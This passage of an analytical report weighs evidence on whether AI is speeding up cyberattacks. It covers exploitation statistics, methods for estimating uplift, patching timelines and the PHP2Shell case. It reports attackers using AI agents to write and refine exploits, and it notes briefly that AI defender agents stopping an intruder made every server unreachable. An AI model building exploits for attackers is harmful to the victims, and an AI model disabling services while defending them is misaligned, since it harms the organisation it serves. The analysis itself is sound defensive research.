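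The number of flaws recorded as exploited also depends on who is looking for attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on a medical records program after more than 100 of its flaws became public in November. VulnCheck set up vulnerable decoy servers in seven countries, and attacks began the day after the first large batch of flaws was published. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit eight flaws and added all eight to its list of exploited flaws, but the US government's list contained none of them. If VulnCheck runs more decoys each year, it will find more exploited flaws even if attackers do nothing new.

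### Does finding more flaws mean more AI uplift?

So far, AI seems to have increased the number of known vulnerabilities more than attackers' ability to exploit them. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) examined 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's conclusion that AI currently helps vulnerability research more than exploitation.

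The 1.3% figure measures what happened to flaws that researchers found with AI. It doesn't measure how often attackers used AI to exploit flaws, including flaws that people had found without it. Attackers who find a flaw with AI also have a strong reason to keep it secret, so it may never be counted.

The definition of AI uplift used here can miss AI's contribution to breaches involving the 14 exploited flaws. If a researcher uses AI to find a flaw and publishes it, and a criminal then exploits it with an ordinary script, uplift is zero because the attacker didn't use AI. Yet the breach might not have happened without AI. Using AI to find and report flaws can also prevent breaches, because firms can fix a published flaw before an attacker discovers it.

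Counts of public exploit code are even less reliable as a measure of attackers' abilities. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 exploits for flaws numbered in 2025, and found that the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by 16.5%. It attributed part of the rise to AI-generated code, much of which was fake or didn't work. AI can therefore raise these counts without making anyone easier to attack.

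### Separating AI from everything else that changed

Researchers in medicine and public policy often have to judge the effect of something that arrived at a known time without an experiment. One method is an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened. In its simplest form,

y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

Here y is the outcome, such as breakout time, t is the date, and T is the date when AI arrived. D is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. The coefficients a and b describe the earlier trend, c is any sudden jump at T, and d is any change in the slope.

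CrowdStrike's breakout times show why the method needs more data than yearly averages. If the average had kept falling by 14 minutes a year, as it did between 2021 and 2022, it would have been 42 minutes in 2025. If it had kept falling by 14% a year, it would have been 53 minutes. The actual average was 29 minutes, so the unexplained drop is 13 minutes under the first projection and 24 under the second. Two data points before the interruption are too few to tell which projection is better. Monthly figures going back several years before ChatGPT would help.

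Even with those figures, it isn't clear which date to use for T. ChatGPT arrived in 2022, but it couldn't run an attack by itself. Coding agents came later, and Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. An analyst who tries many dates will probably find one at which the trend seems to bend. Other changes around that date, such as a new type of phishing, a police operation or a change in how a security company counts, could also explain the bend.

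A comparison group helps with changes that affect all attackers. The method known as difference-in-differences subtracts the change among attackers who didn't adopt AI from the change among those who did:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Growth rates are a better comparison when groups differ a lot in size. PUNK SPIDER went from about 85 intrusions to 198, a rise of 134%. If similar gangs without AI grew by 80% in the same year (an invented figure), PUNK SPIDER would have reached about 152 at their rate. AI could then account for 46 of its 198 intrusions, or 23%, which is far less than the 134% rise suggests.

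The calculation works only if both sets of gangs would have grown at the same rate without AI. That is doubtful, because a gang that is already growing has more money and more reason to try new tools. Researchers can check whether the two sets grew at similar rates before any of the gangs used AI. Similar rates would make the assumption more believable but wouldn't prove it. Researchers also need to know which gangs don't use AI, and the dispute over the MIT paper shows how hard that is to find out.

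Gangs also affect one another. In that paper's table, LockBit's attacks fell from 1,151 in 2023 to 815 in 2024, while RansomHub's rose from 117 to 548. If some of the people who rent ransomware moved from one operation to the other, neither change shows that the attackers became better or worse. If a gang with AI attacks 20 victims that a rival would otherwise have attacked, its count rises by 20 and the rival's falls by 20. The formula then gives an effect of 40, although the total number of breaches hasn't changed.

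Outages could provide a cleaner test, since attackers don't choose when a model stops working. CrowdStrike's chart of forum discussions marks two ChatGPT outages in 2025. If attacks by known ChatGPT users slowed during those outages and other attacks didn't, AI was probably helping the attackers. But this test would miss attackers who had prepared their tools in advance, and if others waited to attack until ChatGPT was working again, the total number of attacks that year would stay the same.

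The trend figures from Verizon, CrowdStrike and VulnCheck don't come from designs like these. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) addresses the question more directly. It examines disclosure and exploitation statistics and concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both. The evidence that AI has sped up discovery is strong, since researchers often say when they used it. Exploitation statistics can show when the pace changed, but attributing the change to AI requires a comparison with attackers or types of attack that AI didn't affect.

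### What an incident database would need to record

Better comparisons depend on better records of individual incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of harm involving AI. Its entry on the FortiGate campaign, *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally*, lists the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the task the AI performed. It has no separate field for the weakness exploited or for what the attacker could have done without AI. The entry's machine-written explanation describes AI as "integral to the attack's success", but its summary also mentions that the attacker used weak credentials and exposed management ports, and AI probably added little at that stage.

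A database shared by incident responders, insurers and AI companies could record both. These fields would be the most useful for measuring uplift:

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| AI use at each stage: found, not found or not checked | Stops analysts from treating missing evidence as evidence that nobody used AI |
| Type of evidence for AI use | Separates an AI company's logs from a guess based on speed |
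| Weakness exploited, and any control that stopped the attacker | Shows whether AI adds more against weak defences |
| Attacker's next best tool, and who made that judgement | Allows an estimate of whether AI was necessary |
| Times of entry, first spread, detection and removal | Keeps intruders who never broke out in the comparison |
| How the incident came to light | Helps to correct for cases that are unusually easy to notice |
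| Incident number shared by all contributors | Prevents double counting, and lets an AI company's records be matched to a victim's |
| Version of the definitions used | Shows when a trend reflects a change in counting |

The database would have to include incidents with no sign of AI, recorded in the same detail. Without them, a rising count of AI incidents can't show whether AI made attacks faster, more successful or more numerous. Contributors should also record failed attacks where they can, because success rates with and without AI can't be calculated from breaches alone.

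## Do basic defences still decide the outcome, or do speed and scale?

Nobody can yet tell from the trend data how much of the rise in attacks is due to AI, but firms still have to decide how to defend themselves. Some experts say that hygiene, meaning routine defences such as patching, strong authentication and limited privileges, will stop AI-assisted attacks just as it stopped earlier ones. Others warn that attackers are becoming so fast and numerous that the old level of hygiene won't be enough. The two sides are often answering different questions, so they disagree less than they seem to.

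### The case for basic defences

In September 2026 Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's Cyber Division, told a conference in Washington that the measures that would have prevented past attacks will also prevent those of the next 18 months. *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* (Geller, 2026) lists identity management, network perimeter monitoring and strong multifactor authentication among these core practices.

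Marcus Hutchins supports this in his MalwareTech article by pointing out that some attacks moved at machine speed long before generative AI. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one in under ten minutes. No security team could have reacted in time, but a system without the flaw it exploited was safe however fast the worm spread. Hutchins applies the same reasoning to ransomware. Intruders often spread by copying credentials from a Windows computer's memory. Windows' Credential Guard feature puts those credentials out of reach, so moving faster doesn't help intruders steal them.

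Hutchins thinks that AI products for security teams often speed up reading alerts when they should speed up the response. If an intruder spreads after 29 minutes and the company needs 30 minutes to lock them out, reading the alert in a millisecond doesn't help. For alerts that are rarely false, he recommends using fixed rules instead of AI agents to isolate the computer and lock the account immediately. Most existing products can do this without generative AI.

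Selena Larson, a researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, argues that AI has made many attacks weaker. Coker (2026), in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, reports her examples from a November talk. Proofpoint often finds malware that doesn't work. A group called TA4903, which used to impersonate US government agencies convincingly, now sends emails that are blank or don't match their subject lines. Larson concluded that "defense is going to remain the same" whatever tools attackers use.

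Her examples are about attack quality, but an attacker may accept lower quality in exchange for volume. For example, with invented figures, if AI halves the success rate of each email but lets a group send five times as many, the group gets 2.5 times as many victims. Proofpoint is also more likely to notice clumsy uses of AI than skilful ones.

One of Larson's examples also supports the concern about speed. In a campaign first seen in August 2026, attackers had language models write an exploit for several browser flaws, using the notes published with the patches. The exploit was noisy and often malfunctioned, so defenders could spot it easily. But people who worry about speed expect AI to make it easier to turn patch notes into attacks, as these attackers did.

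### The case for speed and scale

Murphy and Stone also argue that AI leaves firms less time to patch. Attackers can use a published patch to locate a flaw, but working out how to exploit it used to take skill. Many attacks therefore began only after a researcher had published working exploit code, which gave firms time to patch. While building a test of AI's hacking skills, one of the two exploited several serious flaws within hours, using only Claude Sonnet 3.5 (now far out of date), the public descriptions of the flaws and the history of changes to the code.

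Murphy and Stone conclude that firms that patch slowly will have to patch faster than anyone needed to in the past, and that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough. A patch can also draw attention to similar flaws that have no patch yet. In 2025, Chinese state attackers began using such a flaw in SharePoint days after Microsoft fixed a related one. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make this more common.

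Newer reports support the claim about speed. *The WordPress Chain Massacre* (Ryan A., 2026) describes a chain of attacks that takes over a web server after an initial break-in. Building it would usually take a skilled operator a few weeks, but researchers at the security company Calif built it with OpenAI's Codex in under an hour. The "few weeks" is an estimate. The researchers were also experts who could check the AI's work, so a novice might save less time.

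Criminals have also begun to work this way. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, believes with moderate to high confidence that a profit-seeking group called UAT-10147 uses AI agents to refine exploits, fix failed steps and automate work after a break-in. But the cloud security company Aviatrix reports that the group's ways in include publicly known flaws, three of them with identifiers dated 2019 to 2022. Patching these flaws would have blocked attacks through them, however good the agents were.

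Some people who stress speed recommend much the same defences as Bilnoski. IBM's Steve Wallin, interviewed in *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time* (Townsend, 2026), thinks AI-assisted attacks make proactive security, resilience and recovery more urgent. According to Hutchins, other vendors claim that only AI can stop attackers who move at machine speed. Unit 42 investigated a ransomware intrusion that took ten hours, which is too fast for a company that takes days to respond. But such a company could respond faster with automatic rules, so the case doesn't show that it needs AI.

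Many of these people work for companies with something to sell. IBM and Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, benefit if customers think their current defences are too slow, while Proofpoint benefits if customers think its existing products still work. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) identifies Hutchins as an expert at Expel, which sells security monitoring. Expel competes with the AI services he criticises, but his main advice, to depend less on monitoring, doesn't obviously help his employer. Hutchins also says researchers have often told him they disagree with what marketing departments did to their findings.

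Bilnoski works for the government, Murphy wrote as a Harvard Law School author, and Stone wrote as an independent researcher. Their positions are the easiest to reconcile.

### Three claims that people confuse

| Question | People who stress hygiene | People who stress speed and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Which control would stop the attack? | Patching, strong authentication, limited privileges | Mostly the same controls |
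| What caused the rise in attacks? | Mainly older trends, according to Hutchins | Increasingly AI |
| Will today's level of the control be enough tomorrow? | Often not stated | No |

Bilnoski's prediction is about which controls work. It could be true even if AI caused a tenfold rise in attacks and every firm had to patch ten times faster. It therefore doesn't imply that AI has changed little, or that a firm with average defences can leave them as they are. Likewise, Murphy and Stone's argument for faster patching doesn't imply that patching has stopped working.

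Once these claims are separated, little disagreement remains about what a poorly defended firm should do first. Even Hutchins expects attacks to become faster and more frequent with or without AI, and says firms won't be able to put business convenience ahead of security for much longer.

The unresolved disagreement about cause matters little to a firm deciding whether to patch a server, but it matters a lot to a government deciding whether to restrict AI models, because restrictions can prevent only the attacks that need AI. Hutchins says attackers aren't adopting AI at scale. Cases like UAT-10147 show that some have adopted it, but not how many.

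Hutchins would have a well-defended firm spend its next dollar on hardening, while vendors of AI monitoring would have it spend that dollar on faster detection. The better choice depends on which of the firm's controls become weaker as attackers speed up, and patching is the clearest example of a control that does.

### What 43 days to patch means

The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Suppose a firm installs a patch 43 days after its release. The firm is exposed for 13 days if attackers start exploiting the flaw on day 30, but for 42 days if they start on day 1, even though its patching hasn't changed.

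| Firm installs the patch on | Exposure if attacks start on day 30 | Exposure if attacks start on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 14 | None | 13 days |
| Day 32 | 2 days | 31 days |
| Day 43 | 13 days | 42 days |

The starting days in this example, 30 for the attack and 32 for the patch, are invented. If attackers struck on day 1 instead of day 30, and the firm patched on day 43 instead of day 32, its exposure would rise from 2 days to 42. Faster attacks would account for 29 of the 40 extra days and slower patching for 11. These two parts don't overlap, so the increase can be divided in only one way.

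The firm that patches on day 14 best illustrates Murphy and Stone's point. It had no exposure when attacks started on day 30, but now it is exposed for 13 days. Patching still works once the firm does it, but a 14-day deadline is no longer fast enough. Most businesses in the UK survey mentioned earlier had no policy of patching even within 14 days.

Scale makes the exposure more dangerous. If each day of exposure carries a 1% chance of a breach, the total chance is 12% over 13 days and 34% over 42 days. If AI doubles the daily chance to 2%, the chance over 42 days rises to 57%.

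In the past, patching within 43 days was sometimes quick enough. WannaCry began about two months after Microsoft released a patch, and the Equifax intrusion began 68 days after the flaw was announced, so a firm that reliably patched everything within 43 days would have closed both flaws before the attacks.

However, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The 43-day median fix time probably covers only completed fixes, so a typical flaw on the list may stay open much longer.

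Security teams may have patched about as many flaws as before, despite the fall to 26%. Tenable says they had nearly 50% more of these flaws to patch. A team that fixed 38 out of 100 one year and 26% of about 150 the next would have fixed 39, almost the same number. That increase came before the surge in flaws found with AI in 2026, which has probably left teams further behind. Tenable recommends prioritising the most dangerous flaws instead of trying to patch everything faster. It sells a product for doing so, but the advice makes sense when attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws.

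### PHP2Shell as a test

PHP2Shell is a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. An attacker could use them to run code on a server without logging in. A security audit found one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it. Greig (2026) explains in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that PHP's small team couldn't agree on a fix, partly because it might break other software.

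In 2026, the Calif researchers used AI to build working exploits (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). A review by AI companies raised the alarm in August. The developers then prepared patches in secret, but someone leaked the news by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that this person didn't know about the restrictions.

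The patches came out on 21 October, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. According to company statements collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days earlier, though it isn't clear that the attempt would have worked on a real system. No patching deadline could have protected anyone from an attack made before the patches were released.

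Yet the feared mass break-ins didn't happen. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks by 26 October, but no mass exploitation. By 29 October, the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks. In early December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

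The small number of breaches can't settle that question, because either successful patching or a weak threat could explain it. The patching was unusual. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the patching as worldwide, and the hosting company DreamHost updated its entire network. A firm that took the usual 43 days would have finished patching on 3 December, the day Irei's postmortem came out.

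The flaws were also hard to exploit. Tsai links to an explanation by the computer scientist Steve Bagley that the attack works on a quiet test server, but ordinary traffic on a busy one disrupts it. The security company Wiz had found no public exploit that worked against any target, although some of its partners had private exploits that worked against several kinds of target.

Comparing patched servers with similar unpatched ones would show whether patching or the difficulty of the attack mattered more. The closest available substitute is decoys, which researchers deliberately leave vulnerable. One researcher's decoys recorded a successful attack by 24 October, but Wiz had seen only a limited number of attempts. This suggests that in the first week, the difficulty of the attack mattered at least as much as patching.

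Earlier campaigns also suggest that a reliable exploit and ordinary automation can be enough for a mass attack, and that a long list of targets achieves little without a reliable exploit. Tech Newsday's *Over 59,000 Next.js servers hacked in 48 hours in credential-theft campaign* (2025) describes automated attacks on unpatched web servers and doesn't mention AI. By contrast, The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers tried to exploit a flaw in the Joomla website software on more than 560,000 targets and succeeded on only 77, or about one in 7,000.

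#### The attack on firewalls

The most serious known use of PHP2Shell was narrow and well prepared. An attacker found about 19,000 firewalls with an internet search tool, picked 240 of them as targets, and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. (The security company Dream, which discovered the campaign, counts 25 servers.) On 22 of them the attacker only left a way to return later, so more damage may still follow. The attacker went further on the other two, which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

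AI's contribution to this campaign is uncertain. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) reports that the attacker had installed Claude Code and set up a hacking tool with two Chinese models. The style of about 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them, but Dream had no direct evidence of this. Dream sells AI security products and used one to find the campaign, so its caution about AI's role makes the account more credible.

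This case supports both sides. The attacker came in through the firewalls' management pages, so keeping those pages off the internet would have blocked this route even without a patch, as it would have in the FortiGate campaign. But the attacker struck within three days of the patches' release, and a firm with a typical patching schedule would have remained exposed for weeks.

Even a firm that patched quickly might have had no update to install. The firewalls ran versions of PHP older than any the PHP team fixed on 21 October, so their owners probably depended on the manufacturer for an update. Murphy and Stone describe the same problem after Heartbleed, a flaw found in widely used encryption software in 2014. Many firms had to wait weeks for suppliers to rebuild their products, and some suppliers had gone out of business.

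### How well do specific controls work?

Insurers are in a good position to measure controls, because they know what defences their customers have and which customers make claims. The usual measure is

effectiveness = 1 − (breach rate with the control / breach rate without it)

In a hypothetical example, 1% of firms with multifactor authentication and 4% of firms without it suffer a breach in a year, so multifactor authentication appears to be 75% effective. But firms that use it probably patch faster too, and faster patching may explain some of the 75%. An insurer that made multifactor authentication compulsory for some firms could help separate the two effects by comparing the change in those firms' breach rate with the change in other firms' rate, a method called difference-in-differences.

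Murphy and Stone cite one academic study, Kwon and Johnson (2014), which compared security spending in healthcare and found that voluntary investment before any breach was the strongest indicator of good results. This supports acting early, but the study covers spending in general rather than any specific control, and it predates AI-assisted attacks. Organisations that invest voluntarily may also be better run in other ways.

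Because of volume uplift, a control can stop the same share of attacks as before and still allow more breaches. Suppose multifactor authentication stops 99% of attempts to log in with a stolen password, so that 10 out of 1,000 succeed. If AI raises the number of attempts to 10,000, the control would have to stop 99.9% to keep successes at 10.

This calculation doesn't apply to every control. A closed management port blocks the ten-thousandth attempt as reliably as the first, and a password that isn't stored on a computer can't be copied from it at any speed. Hutchins's argument is strongest for controls like these. Murphy and Stone's argument is strongest for controls that depend on how fast attackers move or how often they try, such as patching deadlines, employees' ability to spot phishing and security teams' reading of alerts.

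Multifactor authentication offers only partial protection because attackers can sometimes bypass it. For example, they could exploit PHP2Shell, a software flaw, without logging in. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that attackers used the flaw to reach password hashes and multifactor authentication secrets at a European government body, and that there were signs they used AI agents. An attacker who has the secret behind a user's login codes may be able to generate valid codes. If attackers shift from stolen passwords to software flaws, multifactor authentication will prevent a smaller share of breaches, even though it will work as well as before against stolen passwords.

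An insurer testing whether a control holds up against AI would ideally compare claims from attacks with and without AI, but investigators often can't tell whether the attacker used it. Calculating the control's effectiveness separately for each year and entry route would be more practical. If patching within two weeks prevented 80% of breaches through known flaws in 2024 and 50% in 2026 (invented figures), the two-week deadline would have become less protective, but the insurer still wouldn't know whether AI was the reason.

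Patching stopped the FortiGate attacker, but the strongest models later took over a hardened test network that nobody was monitoring. Good basic defences therefore seem sufficient against most criminals today, but it would be risky to assume that the same defences will stop them once they have models like those.

### AI for defenders, and slow adoption

Defenders can use AI too, and Murphy and Stone think it could help them most with keeping track of a firm's systems. In 2017, Equifax's staff patched most of its systems within days but missed one old web application, which attackers used to break in. Software that continually catalogued the company's systems would probably have found it.

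AI can also write patches, but a lack of patches rarely delays firms. Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws, found that 96.9% of those it reported to developers were fixed before its deadline for making them public. Firms then take weeks or months to install the fixes. Murphy and Stone expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in detecting intruders, but only after expensive work to fit AI into each company's network.

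Hutchins is more doubtful about letting AI agents handle intrusions. An attacker's agent needs only one route to its goal and usually finds out at once whether a step has worked, whereas a defender's agent has to recognise false alarms, keep services running and make sure that the intruder has gone. The experiment with AI defenders described earlier lends his doubts some support, because the agents that stopped the attacker on the larger network also made every server unreachable. But the agents were good at hardening machines quickly, a use of AI that both sides of the debate could support.

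Better tools don't remove the organisational reasons for delay. Years before its breach, Equifax audited its patching, found eight main deficiencies and missed the deadlines it set for fixing them. The PHP developers knew about one of their flaws for two years. Both groups knew about the problem but were short of staff or time, couldn't agree, or feared breaking something.

In October, alarm over PHP2Shell overcame that reluctance for a few days. Firms can't take their websites offline for each of the more than 100,000 flaws recorded this year, so those that want to keep up will need automatic updates and will have to accept that one occasionally breaks something.
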